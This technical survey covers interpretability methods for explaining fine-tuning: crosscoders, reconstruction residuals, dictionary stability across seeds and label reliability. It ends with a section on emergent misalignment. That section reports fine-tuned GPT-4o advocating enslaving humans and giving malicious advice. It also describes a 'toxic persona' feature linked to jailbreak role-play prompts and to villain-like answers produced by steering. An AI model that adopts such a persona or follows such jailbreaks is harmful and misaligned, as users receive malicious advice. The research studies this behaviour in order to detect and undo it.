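*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) addresses the limit that Minder and colleagues left open. It examines a method in which a student model writes its own answers, a stronger teacher scores every token, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Yu, Ye and colleagues trained crosscoders on three models together: the student before training, the student after it, and the teacher.

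To see what one version of the student is doing, Yu and colleagues put its activation into both student inputs and hold the teacher's fixed. They call this the swap readout. Leaving the other student's input empty fails because the two students are so similar that the difference between their activations is only 7 to 12% as long as the activations. If the first student's activation is h and the second's is h + δ, the encoder receives (E₀ + E₁)h + E₁δ. Since δ is small, training determines the sum E₀ + E₁ well but leaves the difference between the two matrices close to its random starting values. With the same activation in both inputs, only the sum matters. Doing this for each student in turn gives two separate lists of feature activations, which show whether an old feature is active at new times.

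In three training set-ups, no feature that had been active at least ten times before training disappeared, and no new ones appeared. More than 98% of the frequently used features changed in frequency by less than 20%. About one in ten of the active features changed on any given token, so the student used much the same features but on slightly different tokens.

A crosscoder biased towards shared features would tend to show no new features even if some existed, and a new direction missing from the dictionary would end up in the reconstruction residual. Yu and colleagues partly answer this worry for one training stage, a warm-up in which the student imitates the teacher's answers before distillation begins. A crosscoder not trained on the warmed-up student reconstructed it as well as it reconstructed the original student, which leaves little room for large new directions. They limit their conclusion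 to this kind of warm-up, since other work has found new features after training on solutions from a separate, stronger model.

The warm-up also provided a test by intervention. Yu and colleagues measured how it had changed each feature at each token, and added exactly that change, at one layer, to a student that had been distilled without it. They also subtracted the change from a student that had been through the warm-up. As a control, they shuffled which feature received which change. The scores are average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems:

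| Student | Unmodified | Measured change | Shuffled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without warm-up, change added | 18.6% | 21.3% | 15.9% |
| With warm-up, change removed | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.4% |

The warm-up added 3.3 points, and adding or removing the measured change accounted for 2.7 of them (82%). This is close to the test of sufficiency and necessity described at the start, since the edit was the size that training produced and there was a control for edits of the same general kind. However, the 95% interval for the gain is wide, from 0.5 to 6.0 points, so the true share could be as low as 15%. Yu and colleagues also did not patch in the change in the reconstruction residual by itself, the comparison that seriously weakened the feature account of chat tuning.

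## How much lies outside the dictionary

Over a whole answer, the reconstruction residual contributed about as much to the chat model's behaviour as all of the crosscoder's features combined, so it is important to know what the residual contains and when later layers use it.

Researchers often call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter", but the term can mean the share of variance that a dictionary fails to reproduce, the part of that share that would remain however large the dictionary became, or the rise in the model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The survey by Shi and colleagues discusses dark matter both as something to measure and as a failure of the method, alongside the error that accumulates through repeated replacement. An explanation of fine-tuning needs a different quantity, the share of the behavioural change that passes through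 Δe.

### Linear and nonlinear error

If the residual were noise, nothing about the activation would predict it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of it is predictable. They ran about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models through public dictionaries and fitted a matrix B that predicts the residual e from the activation h:

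e = Bh + n

They call Bh the linear error and n, which the matrix cannot predict, the nonlinear error. They summarize their results by saying that the matrix predicts about half of the error vector and that a similar linear fit predicts over 90% of the variance in its size. The detailed results range from 15 to 72% for the vector and from 70 to 95% for its squared length, depending on the model, layer and dictionary.

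A missing feature produces linear error, as in the earlier toy case, where the dictionary had no direction along the third axis. The residual there was always (0, 0, h₃), which a matrix can compute exactly from h. Thresholds produce nonlinear error. If a feature has a threshold of 1, inputs of 0.5 and 0.9 leave residuals of 0.5 and 0.9, but an input of 1.1 passes through and leaves no residual. No straight line fits those three points.

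With the number of active features held fixed, larger dictionaries had less linear error at the middle layers, presumably because they had learned some of the missing features. The nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the variance at those layers and fell somewhat at others. Engels and colleagues extrapolate from the trend and expect some linear error to remain even in very large dictionaries, perhaps because activations have dense components that are not sums of a few features.

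They suspect that the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the dictionary introduces. They trained new dictionaries on each kind of error. The dictionary for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are real but small. A better procedure for choosing feature activations, with the directions unchanged, reduced the total error by 3 to 5% and hardly affected the nonlinear part, so a poor encoder is not the main cause.

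Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error also hurts predictions.

For fine-tuning, subtracting the equation for the base model from the equation for the fine-tuned one gives

Δe = BΔh + Δn

if the same matrix fits both models. A direction that training strengthened and the dictionary lacks would appear in BΔh, where an analyst could look for it, and a larger dictionary might eventually include it. If training instead pushed many features to just below their thresholds, the change would appear in Δn, and a larger dictionary would probably not help. The condition that one matrix fits both models is a serious one, however. If the base model hardly used a direction, its activations provide little information about the corresponding part of B.

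### Two measurements that seem to conflict

Two papers from 2026 reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether the residual matters. Li, Yue and Gao (2026), in *SelectTTRL*, wanted to identify the test problems on which further training would be most useful. They built a "correctness" direction v from Qwen3-8B's activations, by subtracting the average for incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions from the average for correct ones. They then scored the model's responses to 30 competition mathematics problems by the cosine similarity between each response's activation and v. Because the activation is an exact sum, the score is too:

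cos(h, v) = Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·v)/‖h‖ + (b·v)/‖h‖ + (e·v)/‖h‖

To find out which part of the sum distinguishes high scores from low ones, Li and colleagues compared the five highest-scoring problems with the five lowest:

| Part of the activation | Share of difference | Five highest | Five lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction residual | 57.2% | 0.0468 | 0.0171 |
| Features | 47.6% | 0.0797 | 0.0550 |
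| Constant b | −4.8% | 0.0529 | 0.0554 |
| Whole score | 100% | 0.1793 | 0.1276 |

The residual supplies 26% of the score in the high group and 13% in the low group, but 57% of the difference between them. A part of the activation that seems minor in each group can therefore account for most of the difference, as the residual may have done in the comparison of base and chat models.

The 57% is uncertain because it comes from ten problems and one model, and because choosing problems by their total score favours whichever part varies most, whatever the reason. Alignment with the correctness direction is also a poor predictor of influence on the answers. Adding the direction during generation helped the model solve at most one more of the 30 problems. Ablating single features, with the residual left in place, reduced the number solved by between one and three, but two ablations that each reduced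 it by three lowered the average score by very different amounts, 0.0123 and 0.0018.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can predict text better without the residual. For each token, the method finds the layer whose activation matters most for predicting the next token, passes that activation through a dictionary, and writes the reconstruction back. In a Llama model with one billion weights, this lowered the cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, by about 0.20 compared with the unmodified model. The method normally uses the true next token to choose the layer, which could leak information about the answer, but the gain was just as large when the model's own best guess was used instead. None of the dictionaries trained on a single layer had this effect.

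Zeng and colleagues explain the gain through the prediction gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation most improves the prediction. The average absolute cosine similarity between the residual and this gradient was 0.0103, below the 0.0176 expected for random vectors. For the reconstruction it was 0.0420. They then split the residual into a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back to the reconstruction:

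| Activation supplied to the model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3.778 |
| Reconstruction plus parallel part | 3.667 |
| Reconstruction plus perpendicular part | 4.108 |

The perpendicular part hurts, and its effect is three times as large as the benefit from the parallel part. A gradient can fail to capture such an effect because it describes only very small changes. For example, if the prediction error near some activation is −x + y²/2, the gradient at the origin lies entirely along x, but a step of 1 along y still raises the error by 0.5. Each gradient also covers only the prediction at a single token, while the same activation can affect predictions at later tokens through the model's attention layers.

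This explains much of the apparent conflict. A residual that is nearly orthogonal to the prediction gradient can still be relevant to behaviour, because a correctness direction that separates responses to different problems need not point along the gradient for the next word. If the gradient is (1, 0) and the correctness direction is (0.6, 0.8), a residual of (0, 1) has no alignment with the gradient and an alignment of 0.8 with correctness. The dictionaries also differ, since ScopeSAE is trained on activations selected for their influence on the next token, so its residual may contain less useful information than an ordinary dictionary's.

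In the ScopeSAE experiment, "better" also means predicting the text more accurately, not matching the original model more closely. By the paper's measure, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 495, compared with 109 for an ordinary dictionary of similar design. When the researchers retrained the decoder to match the original model, the divergence fell to 98 and the gain became a loss of 0.07. An explanation of fine-tuning has to account for the model as it is, including its mistakes. If training has taught a model to give bad medical advice, a reconstruction that makes it predict ordinary text more accurately may have removed part of what needs explaining.

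### What an optimal dictionary can omit

Some omissions follow from the dictionary's training objective and would occur even if training worked perfectly. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet when the objective penalises the total strength of the features. One of these conditions determines which concepts can stay in the residual.

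Let u be the direction of a missing concept, s its strength on each token minus its average strength, and σ² the variance of s. For each feature d in the dictionary, with direction w, the condition is

−cos(w, u) lies between the lowest and highest values of λs/σ² on tokens where d is inactive

The penalty λ is the price of making features active. A higher price widens the permitted range, so a sparser dictionary can omit more.

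Suppose the missing concept has strength 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 elsewhere. Then s is 0.9 or −0.1, and σ² is 0.09. If λ is also 0.09, the factor λ/σ² is 1. If the concept occurs independently of feature d, both values of s occur while d is inactive, and the condition allows any cosine between −0.9 and 0.1. This range includes 0, so a concept perpendicular to the feature can remain in the residual.

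Now suppose the concept is "labrador" and the feature is "dog". A labrador is always a dog, so whenever "dog" is inactive, s is −0.1. The range shrinks to a single point, so the cosine would have to be exactly 0.1. Dorrell concludes that an optimal dictionary with a "dog" feature must add some of the labrador direction to that feature, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the model. The reason is easiest to see with plain least squares, where if 30% of dogs in the text are labradors, the best single direction for "dog" is the true dog direction plus 0.3 times the labrador direction.

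These two cases would mislead an analyst in different ways. If fine-tuning strengthens an independent concept that the dictionary omits, the whole change may fall into the residual without changing any feature's activation. If fine-tuning makes a model write about labradors where it used to write about other dogs, the "dog" feature may stay equally active, with part of the new content lying along its direction and the rest in the residual. This second case is a form of leakage, which the dictionary's training objective produces even when optimisation succeeds.

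The theory describes an ideal dictionary and leaves out the limits of real encoders, so it is more useful for identifying what a dictionary may omit than for predicting what a particular dictionary has omitted.

### Using a base-model dictionary after fine-tuning

A dictionary fitted to the base model covers the directions that the base model used most. After fine-tuning, the activations may vary along other directions, which the frozen dictionary can't adjust to cover. Chopra's study used such a dictionary, and the overall activations hardly changed direction. But the dictionary can still reproduce a small change badly, because it wasn't trained to cover directions the base model seldom used.

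Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, turn this mismatch into a number. They take the r directions along which the new activations are strongest and the r directions that the dictionary covers most strongly. If P and Q are the matrices that project onto these two sets of directions, the gap between them is

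G = ‖P − Q‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The extra error from using the dictionary's directions in place of the best ones then satisfies

(γ/2)G² ≤ extra error ≤ ((λ₁ − λₘ)/2)G²

Here λ₁ and λₘ are the mean squared strengths of the new activations along their strongest and weakest directions, and γ is the drop in strength from the r-th direction to the next. Suppose all the new activations lie along one line and the dictionary covers another line at an angle θ to it. Then G² = 2 sin²θ, and the dictionary misses a fraction sin²θ of the activations' squared length. This fraction is 3% at 10 degrees and 25% at 30 degrees.

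Lim and colleagues call G the faithfulness gap, but it measures geometry, not whether features cause behaviour. Their dictionaries have 32 times as many directions as the activation has numbers, enough to span the whole space, so G concerns only the strongest directions.

To close the gap, they rotate the dictionary's directions towards the new activations and then refit them, without changing the encoder. This takes about 2,000 activations and, on the two smaller models, less than three seconds. In GPT-2 Small, on prompts designed to provoke false statements, inserting the original dictionary's reconstruction changed the cross-entropy by 0.0406, while inserting the realigned dictionary's reconstruction changed it by 0.0017. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change fell only from 0.0652 to 0.0602. Either most of the error in that model had another cause, or an adjustment based on 64 directions was too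 coarse for a model that large.

Closing the gap does not by itself make features causally relevant. In one test on GPT-2 with a transcoder (a dictionary that predicts the output of part of a layer from its input), rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to zero, but the effect of removing the top features fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on the paper's scale. The refitting step raised that effect to 0.96.

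Realignment also makes features harder to compare. On a prompt where the next word should be "American", the same three features had a combined preference for nationality words of −0.55 before realignment and +1.39 after it, even though their activations were identical. An analyst who realigned a dictionary to a fine-tuned model would therefore have to compare the features' directions as well as their activations, as with a crosscoder.

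All of these experiments changed the text and kept the model frozen. The mathematics requires only two sets of activations, so it should also apply to a fine-tuned model, but the size of the gap in typical fine-tuning is an open question.

Testing whether a dictionary still fits takes little compute with Dorrell's conditions, one of which forbids any feature from being active only when another one is. Among about 3,700 frequently active features of a GPT-2 dictionary, no pair broke the conditions on the web text used for training or on English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. Violations also became more common as Dorrell applied the dictionary to layers further from its own. One feature that represented islands and beaches in web text was active on nested indentation in code. A label learned from the base model's data can fail in the same way, and running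 this test on a fine-tuned model's activations would at least give some warning.

### What a guarantee would cover

Two groups have tried to replace such spot checks with guarantees. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, bound the original model's average loss using a proxy, which is the same model with a dictionary's reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer. They allow the proxy only those features that appeared in a separate sample of text. With unlimited test data, the bound is

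loss of original ≤ loss of restricted proxy + ε + Cη

Here ε is the average absolute difference in loss that the reconstruction causes, η is the probability that new text requires a feature missing from the sample, and C is the most that such a failure can add to the loss, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. With finite data, the bound includes further terms for sampling error and holds with a chosen probability. It requires the test passages to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the text it covers.

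Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits:

| Layer replaced | Proxy's loss (bits) | Same top prediction as original | Bound with unlimited data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
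| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

At layer 30, the bound is 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05, or about 7.17 after rounding. Layers 4 to 16 cannot pass with any amount of data, while layers 20 to 30 can. However, the standard is very low, since layer 20 qualifies even though the proxy's top prediction matches the original model's only about a third of the time. The certificate also does not show what individual features mean or do, as its inventors acknowledge.

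Errors at the earlier layers started larger and grew more as they passed through the network. These results may partly reflect the set-up, because the experiment used the same rule to select active features for every dictionary instead of each dictionary's own rule. The dictionary that Lim and colleagues tested on a closely related Llama model did far less damage, and in GPT-2 Small the choice of layer made little difference.

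The sampling assumption is the main obstacle for fine-tuning. A certificate from ordinary web text does not cover prompts chosen because they bring out a new behaviour, and one for the base model does not cover the fine-tuned model. Even at layer 30, the reconstruction changes the loss by 0.92 bits on average, which could exceed the whole effect of a narrow fine-tuning run.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a worst-case guarantee that needs no assumption about how often different inputs occur. They start from a sentence, replace words with synonyms, and enclose the resulting activations at one layer in a continuous set H. A dictionary is δ-equivalent to the model on that set if

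|hⱼ − ĥⱼ| ≤ δ for every coordinate j and every h in H

A verification program then computes a value of δ that provably holds for the whole set, including points that no sentence produces. Such programs can't yet handle a full language model, so Ladner and Althoff build the set separately at each layer. The guarantee therefore covers the dictionary's error at that layer but not its effect on later layers.

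For GPT-2, they proved an error bound below 1 at layer 1, but an error of that size is comparable to the change in activations that the synonyms themselves cause. The bounds were larger at later layers, where a direct search also found large errors, so the larger bounds reflected real errors rather than an overly conservative verifier. Including the bound in the training objective for the layer-6 dictionary reduced the bound by about 90%, and the dictionary used an average of 13.9 active features, 81% fewer than before.

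Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20 when synonyms replaced words. Some of this instability comes from the model, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of single-word substitutions. A faithful dictionary's active features should change when the model's computation changes. But a tight bound on reconstruction error does not make the list of top features stable, and feature-level explanations report that list.

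The worst-case bound extends to fine-tuning. If a dictionary is δ-equivalent to both the base and the fine-tuned model on the relevant activations, no coordinate of Δe, the change in the residual, can exceed 2δ, since each model's residual contributes at most δ. The bound is informative only if training changed the activations by much more than 2δ. For example, if δ = 1, a change of 1.5 in any coordinate could lie entirely outside the dictionary.

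## Would another dictionary tell the same story?

An explanation such as "training strengthened feature X" depends on a dictionary trained from one random seed. If feature X is a real part of the mechanism, a dictionary trained from another seed should contain an equivalent feature, and a dictionary of random directions should do worse. Most of the evidence on both points comes from dictionaries for a single model, but faults in a dictionary also affect any comparison of two models made with it.

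### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four common kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, and looked for features that pointed along the true directions.

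When all the directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, counting matches with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for every activation, found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. If real dictionaries behave the same way, they are least reliable for rare concepts, which a narrow fine-tuning run may well target.

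For real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with some parts fixed at random values. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and training determines only when each feature is active. With a frozen encoder, training can adjust the thresholds and directions, but not the random patterns that activate the features. A soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

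The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three random starts. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment; guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

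| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a feature's label to predict which passages activate the feature. The fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

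No single baseline comes close to trained dictionaries on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match them by taking the best baseline for each measure. The soft-frozen decoder, which produces most of the near-ties, can also learn a lot. Suppose a feature starts along direction s and the model represents a concept along a perpendicular direction t. Training can move the feature to 0.8s + 0.6t, which has a cosine of 0.8 with its start and 0.6 with the concept. For comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary concept's direction, but this rules out only a close match.

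The dictionaries with fully random parts do clearly worse on causal editing. The causal editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The trained dictionary scores 0.22 above this level and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. At layer 19 of the same model and in Llama 3 8B, all the dictionaries scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so we can conclude little from the near-ties there.

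Across both models and two dictionary designs, the trained dictionaries did significantly better than the frozen ones on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. Because each dictionary had just three starts, the remaining comparisons are only weak evidence that the two kinds perform equally well.

The near-ties show that a good interpretability or probing score does not by itself establish that a dictionary has learned the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not of dictionaries. Probing picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and in a set that large, some random feature will fit fairly well by chance. Ranking features by activation shift selects them in a similar way. If training moved the activations along one direction, a typical random feature would have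 a cosine of about 0.02 with it, but the best of 73,728 would reach about 0.09. So even a random dictionary will always have a top-ranked feature, and a language model may well find a plausible label for it.

The tests are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests in SAEBench, the standard suite, five times on the same dictionary. For probing with one feature, a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. The gap between the trained and frozen decoders in the table is 0.029, although those figures are averages over three starts and so are steadier than single runs. Chanin also trained four variants of one design from three starts each, and a different variant scored highest on this test for each start.

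Two other tests in the suite, which measure how selectively ablating features removes a concept, did even worse. With 500 features ablated, both gave lower scores to dictionaries that had trained for longer. On artificial data, one of them ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable test, a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, can detect a difference of 0.004. Some of the near-ties may therefore reflect insensitive tests.

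### Dictionaries from different starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random initialization. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, once by decoder directions and once by encoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the share was 42%. Even with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features appeared in only one.

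Many of the unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A convincing label is therefore not evidence that another dictionary would contain the feature. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. Overlap was also higher for older designs, exceeding 90% in earlier work on small GPT-2 dictionaries.

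Dictionaries disagree partly because many of them can reproduce the same data equally well, and only strong assumptions about the data single one out (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025). *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that more data makes two dictionaries more alike if there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. Its experiments on Gemma 2 2B compared dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was near its final quality much earlier. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor reason to trust the individual features of a dictionary trained quickly for a new fine-tuned model.

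Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer the best evidence that the disagreement is less serious than it looks. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one dictionary had a match in the others. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, with a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule than for Llama. Most features had a match either in nearly all the others or in almost none.

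Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Those from different dictionaries covered much the same part of the activation space, so the dictionaries had divided that region in different ways. However, the removal test measured average performance on ordinary text, and narrow fine-tuning could change a model's behavior through features that have little effect on that average.

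### Does the same ablation have the same effect?

Two features can point in the same direction but be active at different times. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found such cases in a toy model with known concepts. In a poorly trained dictionary, 17 of the 22 features that matched a concept in direction were never active when the concept was present. The same was true of 2 of 22 in a well-trained dictionary and 1 of 7 in a small check on GPT-2.

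Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared features by their effects. The study used image encoders, which turn a picture into one vector per patch, so its percentages may not carry over to language models. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match in a dictionary trained from another start, and recorded the changes in the encoder's output, δ and δ′. The ablation carries over if

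Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

with both sums taken over a set of images. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, and also tried to replace the single match with a group of up to eight features or with a weighted sum of all the features in the other dictionary:

| Encoder and layer | Single match passes | Up to eight features | Weighted sum of all |
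|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 1,795 | 1,852 |

Groups hardly helped. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' shared regions, because a group can cover the right direction and still be active on the wrong patches.

No match in a dictionary with random directions passed, but this is an easy control to beat. At the layer where the edit takes place, the error is

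1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely the features' activations agree across patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The best value of r gives an error of 1 − (cρ)², so passing at that layer requires cρ to be at least 0.866. No random direction comes that close. The same formula also shows how lenient the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is, because a pair at that threshold has an error of at least 0.51 even if its activations agree perfectly. The error at the edited layer correctly predicted whether a pair would pass at the output for about 99% of the pairs.

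### How far to trust a label

A feature's label can also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four steps in the usual labelling procedure and measured how consistently each feature's label scored. Their measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, so 1 means perfect consistency and values near 0 mean noise. These are the results for detection, where a model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature:

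| What changed | Pythia 160M | Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Body of text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection was the most stable of the four scores in the study, but after a new draw of passages, the ten features with the best labels overlapped with the previous ten only about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed steady. On Pythia, for example, mean detection ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four bodies of text. The procedure can therefore be reliable for a dictionary as a whole but unreliable for single features, which explanations of fine-tuning depend on.

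Low consistency doesn't prove the labels are wrong. A feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, and consistency is also low when all labels are about equally good. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the noise has one of 0.05, consistency is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0025), or 0.14. But an analyst can't check a label by regenerating it and comparing the wording, because van der Ben and colleagues found that the wording stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

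### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. On this view, two dictionaries can differ and both be useful. Korznikov and colleagues object that people label and steer features one at a time, which only makes sense if individual features mean something.

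Whether training "turned up feature X" can depend on the dictionary. Suppose training changes a two-coordinate activation by (1, 0). Dictionary A has features X = (1, 0) and Y = (0, 1), and dictionary B has P = (0.8, 0.6) and Q = (−0.6, 0.8). In dictionary A, training raised X by 1 and left Y unchanged. In dictionary B, it raised P by 0.8 and lowered Q by 0.6, which also adds up to (1, 0). If all these features were already active, both descriptions are exact, and adding either set of changes to the base model has the same effect.

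The defenders are therefore right that a dictionary can identify a change that produces the behaviour, even if another dictionary would divide that change differently. That may be enough for an analyst who wants to undo or monitor the change. But the names and number of the features involved depend on the dictionary. Claims that something stayed the same are especially sensitive to the choice of dictionary, because dictionary A has an unchanged feature, Y, and dictionary B has none. If Y were labelled "honesty", the claim that training didn't change honesty would hold only in dictionary A.

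The claim is better supported if feature X reappears in nearly every dictionary, as Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features do. Without that evidence, it is safer to say that training moved the activations along a certain direction and that this movement produced the behaviour.

### Controls for a fine-tuning story

Training a second dictionary from a new random start tests whether the explanation depends on the first one. The analyst should repeat the whole procedure with it, including the ranking, labels and interventions, rather than only look for similar directions, and should use newly drawn passages for the labels. In a stricter test, adapted from Li's, the analyst adds each dictionary's measured feature changes to the base model and checks that the outputs change in the same way. The random starts have to be different. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) show in *Ablating Archetypes* that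 dictionaries with a common starting point can look stable simply because training preserves it. Google's public Gemma Scope dictionaries all share one seed, according to Paulo and Belrose, so agreement among them is not independent evidence. Training a new dictionary for a small model is practical, since each of Korznikov and colleagues' took about 12 hours on one processor.

A random dictionary shows how good an explanation the procedure produces when the features mean nothing. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines on the same data as the real dictionary, from several initialisations if possible, and comparing them with the real dictionary on every measure used to support the claim. For fine-tuning, the most useful measure is the share of the behavioural gap that the selected features close. The comparison should use equally small sets of features, because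 tens of thousands of random directions can reproduce almost any change. If 20 features from the real dictionary close 50% of the gap and 20 from a frozen decoder close 45%, the result gives little support to the labels on the real features.

The third control is to fine-tune the base model on harmless data with the same topics, format and length, for the same number of training steps. A feature shift can be real and appear in every dictionary but still result from almost any fine-tuning, which the other two controls would not reveal. For example, if a feature rises by 0.6 after training on bad medical advice and by 0.5 after training on good medical advice, most of the rise is not due to the advice being bad. Vetter and colleagues subtracted such a comparison before ranking their features. The analyst should then run the interventions on both fine-tuned models, because a feature that rises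 equally in both could still affect their behaviour differently.

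## Emergent misalignment: does fine-tuning work by turning up a "toxic persona"?

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. The effect mostly disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

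Wang and colleagues proposed the best-known feature-level explanation. From its original training text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains and cynics. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the features for such speakers, because those features make bad answers more likely. The model then behaves like a villain in other conversations too.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

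Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on good and bad advice in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and on secure and insecure code. All of the bad datasets and none of the good ones produced broad misalignment. They then ranked the features of their dictionary by how much each had risen, on average, across nine misaligned models. A feature's number is its place in this ranking. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength, kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment, adjusted the strength for each of those, and narrowed them to ten.

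The most powerful was feature #10, which they call the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. Its peak activation distinguishes these role-play prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. Six of the other nine features concern sarcasm or mockery.

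Steering towards #10 made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. When offered one wish, for instance, it asked for control over everyone's lives. Steering away from #10 reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues steered in both directions at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical length of an activation at that layer, with the limit on incoherent answers described earlier.

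Two further results support the account. The change in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When the researchers added the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o, its loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost every good one. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss directly by strengthening this feature, although Wang and colleagues say it is still unclear how training does so.

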